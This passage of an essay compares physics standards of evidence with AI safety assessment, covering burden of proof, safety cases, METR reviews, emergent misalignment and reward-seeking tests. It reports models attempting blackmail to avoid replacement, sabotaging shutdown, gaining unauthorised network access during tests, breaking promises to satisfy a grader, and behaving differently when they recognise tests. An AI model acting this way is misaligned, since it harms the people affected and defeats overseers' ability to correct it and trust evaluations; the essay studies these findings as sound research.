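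LIGO was going to publish an exclusion limit, and an event caused by a plane affected it. Keeping the event would mean treating a plane as a possible gravitational wave, and would weaken the limit. Removing it would mean changing the rules after seeing the result. Weinstein calls the argument that followed a "religious war". Those who wanted to keep the event had a point, because a team that is allowed to remove one event for a good reason can usually find a good reason to remove another. But a limit that includes a known plane is hard to defend to outsiders. A sensible compromise would be to publish both limits and explain the difference.

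Weinstein admits that LIGO's later searches were not strictly blind either. To claim five sigma from one event, the team needs to know how often noise in two distant detectors would match by accident. It estimates this by shifting one detector's data in time relative to the other's, by millions of different amounts, so that any matches cannot be real waves. That takes about ten days of data. But astronomers want an alert within about 100 seconds, to point telescopes at the source before it fades. The team therefore has to look at the data before the analysis is finished, then try to complete the rest as if it had seen nothing.

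### LIGO's rehearsal

LIGO and its European partner Virgo also tested the people who would decide whether to announce a detection. They authorised a few members to secretly add fake signals to the detectors, and everyone else agreed to treat any candidate signal as real until an envelope was opened showing whether it was fake.

On 16 September 2010, a strong signal appeared in LIGO's data. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the physicists called it the Big Dog. According to LIGO's account of the exercise, the team alerted several telescopes, which photographed the sky, and then spent months on the analysis. The physicists calculated that noise would imitate such a signal about once in 7,000 years, and they could think of no plausible instrument fault that would explain it. They wrote a paper whose title claimed "evidence" for a direct detection, and a separate Detection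 Committee reviewed all the work. Members of the collaboration then voted unanimously that they had enough evidence to announce the first detection of gravitational waves.

On 14 March 2011, with 300 people in a room in California and another 100 watching by video, the collaboration opened the envelope and learned that the signal was fake. The people who had added it had used old software with two bugs, which made the signal slightly wrong. One of the bugs made it seem to come from the wrong part of the sky.

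The signal was designed to look real, so the unanimous vote was not a failure of judgement. The exercise was useful because it made the collaborations agree on a standard of evidence before they needed one. Weinstein also thinks that knowing the signal might be fake reduced bias, because it gave people hoping for a Nobel Prize a reason to doubt the event, while those who assumed it was fake still had to work on it. A participant writing in Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It* compared the considerable strain to bidding on a $100 million painting without knowing whether it was a forgery.

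The system relied partly on trust. A LIGO technical note describes such signals as "only blind by convention", because any member could have found the traces by breaking the rules.

When a real signal arrived on 14 September 2015, many members assumed it was another test. The leaders told them that nobody had been assigned to add fake signals, and the members checked the records themselves and found no trace of one. They also considered whether a disgruntled former colleague could have planted the signal, but could not work out how anyone would have done it without leaving evidence.

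The collaborations announced the discovery on 11 February 2016, five months after the signal and on the same day that *Physical Review Letters* published the refereed paper. They also released supporting papers, including *Characterization of transient noise in Advanced LIGO relevant to gravitational wave signal* (2016), which describes detector disturbances that might be mistaken for a wave. Other physicists could therefore examine the most likely source of error from the first day.

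The cosmologist Lawrence Krauss tweeted a rumour of a detection within two weeks of the signal, long before the announcement, and repeated it in January. The collaborations replied that they were still analysing their data. This is good evidence that even a group of about a thousand people can keep to its own timetable after a leak.

LIGO could wait more easily than BICEP2 could. No rival could announce the same discovery first, because the only other comparable detector belonged to Virgo, LIGO's partner. Physicists also expected gravitational waves to exist, so LIGO's main risk was announcing a false detection. A team racing a competitor would need a stronger reason to hold back a result for five months, and a rule that binds only one of the competitors might let the other take the credit.

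OPERA and BICEP2 could have used some of LIGO's less demanding methods. OPERA could have asked members who had not worked on the neutrino timing to review it and list every old calibration that the result depended on. The fibre delay, last measured several years earlier, would have been an obvious entry. BICEP2 could have agreed, before seeing its map, how much evidence it would require that a signal did not come from dust.

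### How the three claims ended

| | OPERA | BICEP2 | DAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First announced | September 2011 | March 2014 | Late 1990s |
| What went against the claim | Faults in OPERA's own timing, and contrary measurements | A joint analysis with Planck | Two experiments with the same detector material |
| The authors' position | Withdrawn in 2012 | Withdrawn in January 2015 | Not withdrawn |
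| The journal record | Only the corrected version published | Original paper still there, superseded | Original papers still there |

OPERA's case ended the most tidily, since the journal had not yet published the paper when the faults came to light and had nothing to retract. In July 2012 the collaboration replaced the preprint with a corrected version under the same title, which the journal then published. Hagner and Stanco signed it, as did Ereditato and Autiero. Old links to the preprint now lead to the corrected version. Its abstract doesn't mention that the paper once reported the opposite result, but the introduction does, and one section explains both faults in detail.

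BICEP2's claim ended in a less orderly way. The European Space Agency published the results of the joint analysis on 30 January 2015, a day after French members of the Planck team accidentally posted a summary online. Scientific American's *Gravitational Waves Discovery Now Officially Dead* (2015) quotes George Efstathiou, a Planck researcher, as saying that the BICEP2 team felt it had handled the publicity badly the first time. Everyone had wanted to be more careful with the second announcement, but the leak prevented that.

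News reports said that the team had "withdrawn" its claim. The team did withdraw its interpretation, but the journal does not appear to have retracted the 2014 paper. The journal had no strong reason to, because the detection of B modes still stands and nobody has suggested misconduct. For readers who find only that paper, a prominent link to the joint analysis would be more useful than a retraction, which would wrongly suggest that the data were bad.

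The DAMA collaboration may not have withdrawn its claim partly because nobody has shown it a specific fault. OPERA's physicists could examine the loose connector themselves, and BICEP2's physicists helped carry out the analysis that overturned their result. DAMA's physicists have seen only contrary results from other teams' crystals. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that joint work with the original team is more likely to end a dispute than another contrary result from outside.

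Leaders of an experiment may defend a doubtful result for longer if they expect to be punished for admitting a mistake. OPERA's two leaders lost their positions within five weeks of the disclosure, whereas Kovac of BICEP2 was at the South Pole installing the next set of detectors even before the joint analysis was finished. OPERA's members had reasons besides the faulty cable for their vote against the leaders, but people at other experiments could easily see it as punishment for admitting the mistake.

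## Who bears the burden of proof for claims of AI danger and AI safety

Particle physicists rarely argue about which hypothesis should be the null. Anyone who thinks something new is present has to produce the evidence. People who assess AI models have no such agreement. An assessor can assume a model is safe and ask for evidence of danger, or assume it is dangerous and ask for evidence of safety. Many of their disputes concern misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims or shows dispositions that its developers and users did not intend.

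The choice of null hypothesis matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose testers spend a month on a new model and find nothing alarming, but their tests could easily have missed a serious problem. They can't reject the hypothesis that the model is safe or the hypothesis that it is dangerous. The company therefore releases the model if the null hypothesis is that it is safe, and holds it back if the null hypothesis is that it is dangerous.

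Physicists accept weaker evidence for an exclusion than for a discovery, partly because later data can correct a false exclusion. Declaring an AI model safe resembles an exclusion because it rules out dangers above a certain size. But there may be no later chance to correct a false declaration of safety, so the conventions of physics do not settle who bears the burden of proof.

### The argument for proving danger first

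Some people argue that whoever wants to restrict a model should first show that the danger is real. In their view, a restriction is fairly certain to deprive users of a useful product and the company of income, while the worst dangers are predictions, with no past disasters from which to estimate their probability. They add that each false alarm makes people less willing to listen to the next warning.

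Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect statements of the view that the burden of proof lies with those who claim AI is dangerous, and argue against it. In 2024 some members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models, because they saw little scientific evidence that such models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wants lawmakers to wait until they understand the "marginal risk", meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI, because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate.

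Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors defend the narrower position that only "highly committal" policies need strong evidence. This is easier to accept because it allows modest precautions on weaker evidence.

The claim that no estimate is possible could also be used to dismiss warnings that turned out to be right. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA had dismissed warnings from engineers, who also had no large statistical trials to rely on. People who manage risks often have to use imprecise probabilities based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a decision. The estimates for AI are still unreliable, but that does not justify treating the risk as zero.

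### The argument for proving safety first

The opposing argument is that developers should have to show that their models are safe, because some harms could be irreversible. If the first clear evidence of a danger might be the disaster itself, waiting for that evidence is a bad plan. Developers also hold most of the relevant information, and they profit from a release while other people share the harm if it goes wrong.

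The premise about information is well supported. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it said the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but outsiders still cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

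Casper and colleagues describe an older case from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. They also quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email describing a design fault could later help someone sue. If outsiders have to prove danger, a developer has a reason not to look for it, or at least not to write it down.

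A common objection is that nobody can prove a model will never do harm, so a strict demand for proof would ban everything. Philosophers call a version of this "Pascal's mugging", in which someone invents a disaster so enormous that even a tiny probability of it seems to require action. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. *Probing the Improbable* answers more generally that dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and without a plausible mechanism for either, the two possibilities cancel out. The objection therefore works only against a demand for certainty, and developers can be asked for less than certainty.

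A harder worry to answer is that the party with the most to gain from a reassuring conclusion would write the argument for it. *Probing the Improbable* notes that both advocates and protesters tend to reach the answer they want. It suggests that one team should try to assess the risk objectively while a team of devil's advocates tries to demonstrate the danger, and that the two teams should repeatedly criticize each other's work.

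### Weighing a false alarm against a missed danger

Both arguments depend on the cost of being wrong, and a simple rule compares the costs directly. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C the cost of a false alarm and L the loss from a missed danger. Holding the model back is a mistake if it is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. Releasing it is a mistake if it is dangerous, so the expected cost is pL. Holding it back is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

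p > C/(C + L)

| Loss from a missed danger | Hold back if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal to the cost of a false alarm | 50% |
| 9 times the cost | 10% |
| 99 times the cost | 1% |
| 999,999 times the cost | 1 in a million |

This rule removes the need to choose a null hypothesis and shows where the two sides differ. Someone who thinks the worst outcome is an embarrassing product failure will want a high probability of danger before acting, while someone who fears a global catastrophe will act on a low one.

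The rule and Bayes' theorem together show how much evidence each side should require. Suppose L is 99 times C, which sets the threshold at odds of 1 to 99. A person who initially gives danger a 10% chance should agree to a release after seeing evidence that favors safety by a Bayes factor of 11. A person who starts at 0.1% should agree to hold the model back after seeing evidence that favors danger by a Bayes factor of about 10. A five-sigma result can have a Bayes factor in the hundreds of thousands, so anyone who required one before acting would ignore much weaker evidence that already justified caution.

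A low threshold produces many false alarms. If developers held back a hundred models that each had a 2% chance of being dangerous, about 98 would have been safe. The worry about credibility is therefore reasonable, and C should include it. But an assessor can limit the damage by reporting a 2% chance of danger instead of declaring the model dangerous. ATLAS did something similar when it published the 750 GeV excess without claiming a discovery.

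The threshold from this rule depends on whose losses are counted. A company can lose no more than everything it owns, while the rest of the world could lose far more in a catastrophe. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore set the threshold too high, even if it estimates p honestly. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to have a say in the decision.

### What a clean test record proves

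Developers often support a claim of safety with tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a model fails in a fraction f of situations. The probability that it has no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ, which for small f is about e^(−nf). This drops to 5% when nf is about 3, so testers who see no failures in n trials can say, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Particle searches that record no events likewise set an upper limit of about three on the expected number of events.

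Running 300 trials without a failure puts an upper bound of about 1% on a model's failure rate, and 3,000 trials lower that bound to about 0.1%. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million requests takes three million trials. Even then, a model handling ten million requests a day could fail ten times daily. If a single failure could be catastrophic, testers have no practical way to run enough trials.

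A short record of success is weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues point out that Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was lost, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect the warnings. For so few flights, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is more accurate than 3/n. It gives an upper limit of 28% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, so nine successes were compatible with a disaster on more than one flight in four.

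The bound also holds only if the trials resemble real use and the testers notice every failure. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search left out a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. When Anthropic examined that set in August, it found a fourth incident.

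Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further incidents as severe as the first four. A bound of 3/n on the rate of further incidents would mean little with n set to 481 million, because the scan did not flag most of the transcripts, and those probably gave the models no opportunity for a break-in. The search could also have missed some incidents. If a search finds only a fraction d of the failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(nd), and Anthropic would need a separate test to estimate d.

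A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this, just as timing more neutrinos would not have revealed OPERA's loose cable.

### How physicists argued that a collider was safe

Physicists have had to argue that their own experiments are safe. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more strangelets. Physicists could not settle these concerns by running the collider to see what happened.

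Safety reviews of colliders relied largely on evidence from cosmic rays. These high-energy particles from space have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than a collider can produce, without destroying them. But the comparison is not exact. Anything a cosmic ray creates by hitting matter at rest moves away at great speed and might pass harmlessly through a planet, while two beams that collide head-on could create something slow enough to stay.

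*Probing the Improbable* describes how Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano dealt with this for black holes in 2008. They built their argument in layers:

- Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would decay almost immediately.
- If it did not decay, it would probably keep its electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived.
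- If it was both stable and uncharged, it would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet's natural lifetime, or cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that destroyed dense stars which astronomers can still see.

Each layer of the safety argument matters only if the previous ones fail. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that Mangano later spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰, and objects that a mistake in the estimate is far more likely than that.

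*Probing the Improbable* expresses this objection as a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

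This had already happened with an earlier collider at Brookhaven. Its safety report relied on an analysis that put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion per year. That analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument from the Earth's survival. Nobody is left to observe a destroyed planet, so observers will always find that their own has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

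For the Large Hadron Collider, *Probing the Improbable* supposes that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, at a time when the world population was 6.5 billion. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg thought that nobody had justified a figure that low, and asked for further analysis. They were probably too pessimistic about the collider, because a flaw in a safety argument does not make the machine dangerous, and the argument's layers gave some protection if one of them failed. But they were right that a safety report should include an estimate of the chance that its argument is flawed.

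Physicists could point to cosmic rays, which cause natural collisions more energetic than their own. AI developers have no evidence as strong, because their experience comes mostly from models less capable than the new one. They also have no theory that predicts a model's behaviour as reliably as physicists can predict the behaviour of matter. The chance of a flaw in their safety arguments must therefore be much higher than 1 in 10,000.

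### Acting before the evidence arrives

Governments face similar decisions about whole industries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls their problem the "evidence dilemma" because AI systems are improving quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may impose rules that prove useless, but waiting may leave them unprepared for harm.

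Casper and colleagues argue that waiting does not solve this, because good evidence will not necessarily appear by itself. Developers choose what to disclose, researchers tend to study the harms that are easiest to measure, and much of the research depends on industry money. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems (like a ban on a food ingredient), from process rules, which govern how developers work (like a requirement to print nutrition facts). Weak evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, such as registering large models, assessing their risks and reporting incidents.

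The decision rule supports this distinction. When the probability of danger is small, a measure that costs a hundredth as much as a ban and averts a tenth of the loss is justified at about a tenth of the probability needed to justify the ban. If a ban were justified above 1%, the measure would be justified above about 0.1%.

Casper and colleagues also consider the fear that paperwork will lead to stricter regulation later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers that stricter rules were necessary, which is a proper use of evidence. Their comparison with the tobacco industry is less convincing. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", and the wording resembles recent statements about AI. But people could have made the same request about a risk that turned out not to exist. The resemblance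 is a reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

### Safety cases and METR's reviews

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic has published documents that come close to safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe, and described it as "very low, but not fully negligible".

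Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims. Some are about the models, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. Others are about what would happen if a model were misaligned. As in the black hole argument, the later claims are meant to help if the earlier ones fail, but here the layers are weaker. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

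The layers may also share a weakness. Anthropic supports its judgement of "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. It also acknowledges in its report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, those two lines are weaker than they seem, and the four are not independent checks.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its automatic filters against chemical and biological misuse, and revised an earlier risk rating as a result. Mistakes in AI safety assessments therefore do occur in practice.

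In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

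This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

Whether the verdict would count for or against Anthropic depends on the null hypothesis. METR found nothing to overturn a presumption that the models are safe, but if Anthropic has to demonstrate safety, it had not yet done so. The decision rule would give an answer only if "low" were defined as a number, since it could mean 2% or one in a million. METR's reason for agreeing relies on a model's lack of ability, so the argument has to be made again for each more capable model.

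METR has reached similar conclusions about another danger, that AI models will automate research and speed up progress more than people can manage. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of that risk as "very low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

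In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that most of the companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence about the risk of losing control of AI and publish enough of it for other scientists to judge for themselves. Publishing it would also let outsiders judge the investigators, who might otherwise be too friendly to the companies that give them access.

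Even with better evidence, someone must decide what a company has to do when its evidence falls short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point while nobody can measure the risk well, because a rigid rule might stop a safe model over a poor test. But without such a commitment, or a law that replaces it, a developer can release a model it has failed to prove safe.

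## What a shared standard of evidence for AI misalignment could require

Particle physicists argue about whether five sigma is the right threshold, but they agree on what a p-value means and how to estimate a background. People who test AI models for misalignment lack this kind of agreement. Two teams can both study "deception" while using different definitions, scenarios and scoring methods, and they have no shared standard for how much evidence they need to claim that a model deceives people. Several groups proposed conventions in 2025 and 2026, partly because some experiments had produced striking results that were hard to interpret.

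### Lessons from ape language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers collected anecdotes like this without calculating how often meaningful combinations would occur by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted every sign. Terrace found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim, and that one 16-sign "sentence" was just a repeated demand for an orange.

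Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in much of the work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated interpretations. In one well-known story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. In another study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers on purpose and reported that the models did so. A scheming model could produce this result, but so could one that was only following instructions.

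Researchers who build such tests have accepted much of this criticism, but they point out that controls matter more for some claims than for others. An estimate of how often a model would misbehave means little without a control. One clear example may be enough to show that a model can carry out an elaborate scheme, if the scheme is too complicated to be an accident. One counterexample also disproves a claim that a model never does something.

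They also defend words such as "deceive". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster is weak evidence of what the actor is like. A defender can reply that users deal with the character, so the character's behaviour is what matters.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that the importance of an outcome should not change how anyone assesses the evidence, in reply to another objection, that researchers should accept weak evidence of scheming because it could be catastrophic. Their reply fits the decision rule for false alarms and missed dangers, in which high stakes lower the threshold for acting but do not change the probability of danger.

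### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

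*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the study's two good controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second control is especially informative because it shows that insecure code alone is not enough to produce the effect.

The size of the effect is much less certain. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the original team had picked afterwards because their results were interesting. On 48 questions that the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%. Choosing questions after seeing the answers is like choosing a search range after seeing where the bump in the data is, so 6% is the better estimate.

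Even that figure depends on the judge, another language model that scores the answers. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same set of answers with different judges and cutoffs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on harmless but odd material. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on toilet humour.

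These figures mean that a rate of about 5% is evidence of emergent misalignment only if a suitable control gives a lower rate. They do not account for the original result, however, because they come from a different model and judge, and GPT-4o showed no such effect after training on secure code.

Two independent teams have reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI created new training data and used a stricter judge for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 new test prompts and extended the experiment to 12 open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

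| Study | What it changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | New data on code and eight other subjects, such as health and car repair | Broad misalignment after bad answers, none after good ones |
| Schreiber and Goldstein, GPT-4o | New prompts and a different judge | Misaligned answers rose by 13 percentage points |
| Schreiber and Goldstein, open models | The same, with 12 other models | Consistent effect in 2 models, inconsistent in 3 |

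OpenAI's team also obtained the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each answer instead of examples to copy. The effect is therefore well established in GPT-4o, but it is not a general property of language models. Among the open models, it appeared consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained each open model twice, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. In one 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the effect was highly significant in the second run but not in the first. Hundreds of answers from one fine-tuned model can measure that model precisely, but they don't show how the next training run will turn out. A p-value based only on those answers leaves out the variation between runs, just as a statistical uncertainty leaves out the error from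 a badly calibrated clock.

Both teams found apparent remedies. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment by fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples. Schreiber and Goldstein avoided it in 71% of cases by stopping training early, while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about its task. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide the problem without removing it. A model may behave well on ordinary questions but misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data, for example by containing a code template. Researchers who claim to have fixed a model therefore need to test it in those contexts.

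### Blackmail in a staged scenario

In June 2025 Anthropic published a test in which a model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. The model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), the scenario left it only two real options, to accept its replacement or to attempt blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

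The models may simply have recognised a test and played along. Anthropic checked this by reading the reasoning that Claude Opus 4 wrote before it acted. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that the model blackmailed "far more" when it had stated that the scenario was real. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, but Anthropic did not control which runs produced that statement, so something else about those runs might have led to both the statement and the blackmail. A model's written reasoning also does not always show why it acts.

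Critics mostly accept that the models wrote the threats but dispute the cause, as happened with BICEP2's signal. Summerfield and colleagues point out that Anthropic's own supplementary material described how the scenario closed off other solutions and put strong pressure on the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes a commentator whose test suggested that the apparent self-preservation depended on one line in the instructions about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. If so, the model may have been following a hint. The commentator still found this worrying, because people will write careless instructions in real life too.

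Anthropic presented the scenario as a stress test, which can succeed without being realistic. The results show that several leading models would blackmail someone under some conditions, which developers needed to know. But they do not establish how often a model would do so in an ordinary office, or that it wanted to survive.

Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one feature at a time. Testers could delete the suggestive line, offer a harmless third option, or keep the conflict between two instructions but make it trivial. For the trivial conflict, Summerfield and colleagues suggest requiring a model to recommend one dessert after it learns that another is better. If the model wavers as much over desserts as it does when threatened with shutdown, the conflict itself is probably the cause, and the threat adds little.

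A related claim, that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down out of self-preservation, has already failed to hold up fully under this kind of examination. Gupta and colleagues cite a later investigation that traced much of the sabotage to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish a task.

### A test designed to separate two motives

A model may behave well because it shares its developers' aims, or only because good behaviour earns a high score in training. Both kinds of model act the same way as long as the scoring program, or "grader", rewards what the developers want. More tests of the usual kind would not distinguish them, just as more observations at 150 GHz could not distinguish gravitational waves from dust.

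In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made the two motives predict different behaviour. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and fine-tuned two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

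Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to finish a programming task. The first copy should keep its promise more often if a model follows its developers, and less often if it follows the grader.

The team tested an early and a late version from one training run of OpenAI's o3. Neither had received safety training, so the results do not describe the product OpenAI released.

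| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing raised the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. Each percentage behind these odds comes from about 300 tests. If we treat the tests as independent, the difference in the late version is about 30 sigma, too large to plausibly be due to chance.

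The remaining doubts concern systematic error, as they did for OPERA, and several parts of the design address them. In preliminary experiments, the documents described only one party's wishes, and models tended to treat everyone else as wanting the same thing. The team removed this ambiguity by giving the two parties opposite wishes. It also tried other pairs of parties in separate tests on programming style. The late version was more responsive to the grader than the early one, but its responses to conflicts between users, OpenAI's leaders and European law had changed little.

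The team tested the method on models it had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tests. The team also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research, a separate organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. In one test of programming style, the first model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for its original version. The second shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for its original version.

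Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run. They also had to adjust the method extensively before it worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model could just mean that the method had failed. Fine-tuning on the documents might have changed more than the intended beliefs. The design still gives much better evidence about motive than the blackmail scenario does, because the team changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

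### Which standards exist, and who has adopted them

The proposal closest to a general standard for misalignment comes from Gupta and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. They want researchers to state which of three kinds of claim they are making:

- A behavioural claim states how often a model does something in a given setting, according to a given method of scoring.
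- A functional claim states that the behaviour reliably causes some harmful effect, such as misleading people.
- A causal claim states why the behaviour happens, and requires an experiment that changes the suspected cause.

By this classification, the blackmail rates are behavioural evidence, although many people read them as evidence of a motive. Højmark and colleagues have causal evidence, but for a narrower claim. A similar classification would have been useful for BICEP2, to separate its detection of B modes from its explanation for them.

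Gupta and colleagues also make 12 recommendations, including testing alternative explanations and checking the judge. They suggest that behavioural evidence can justify monitoring a model, but that a safety case needs causal evidence if it has to hold in unfamiliar conditions. This partly answers the worry that a stricter standard would delay precautions, because a government can act on uncertain evidence without calling it settled.

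Other proposals concern how researchers document and check their claims. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles, with a scoring system that funders and journals could use. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want NeurIPS, a major conference, to require papers to list every safety claim they make and the material needed to check it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for how developers report tests for chemical and biological dangers, but it doesn't cover misalignment.

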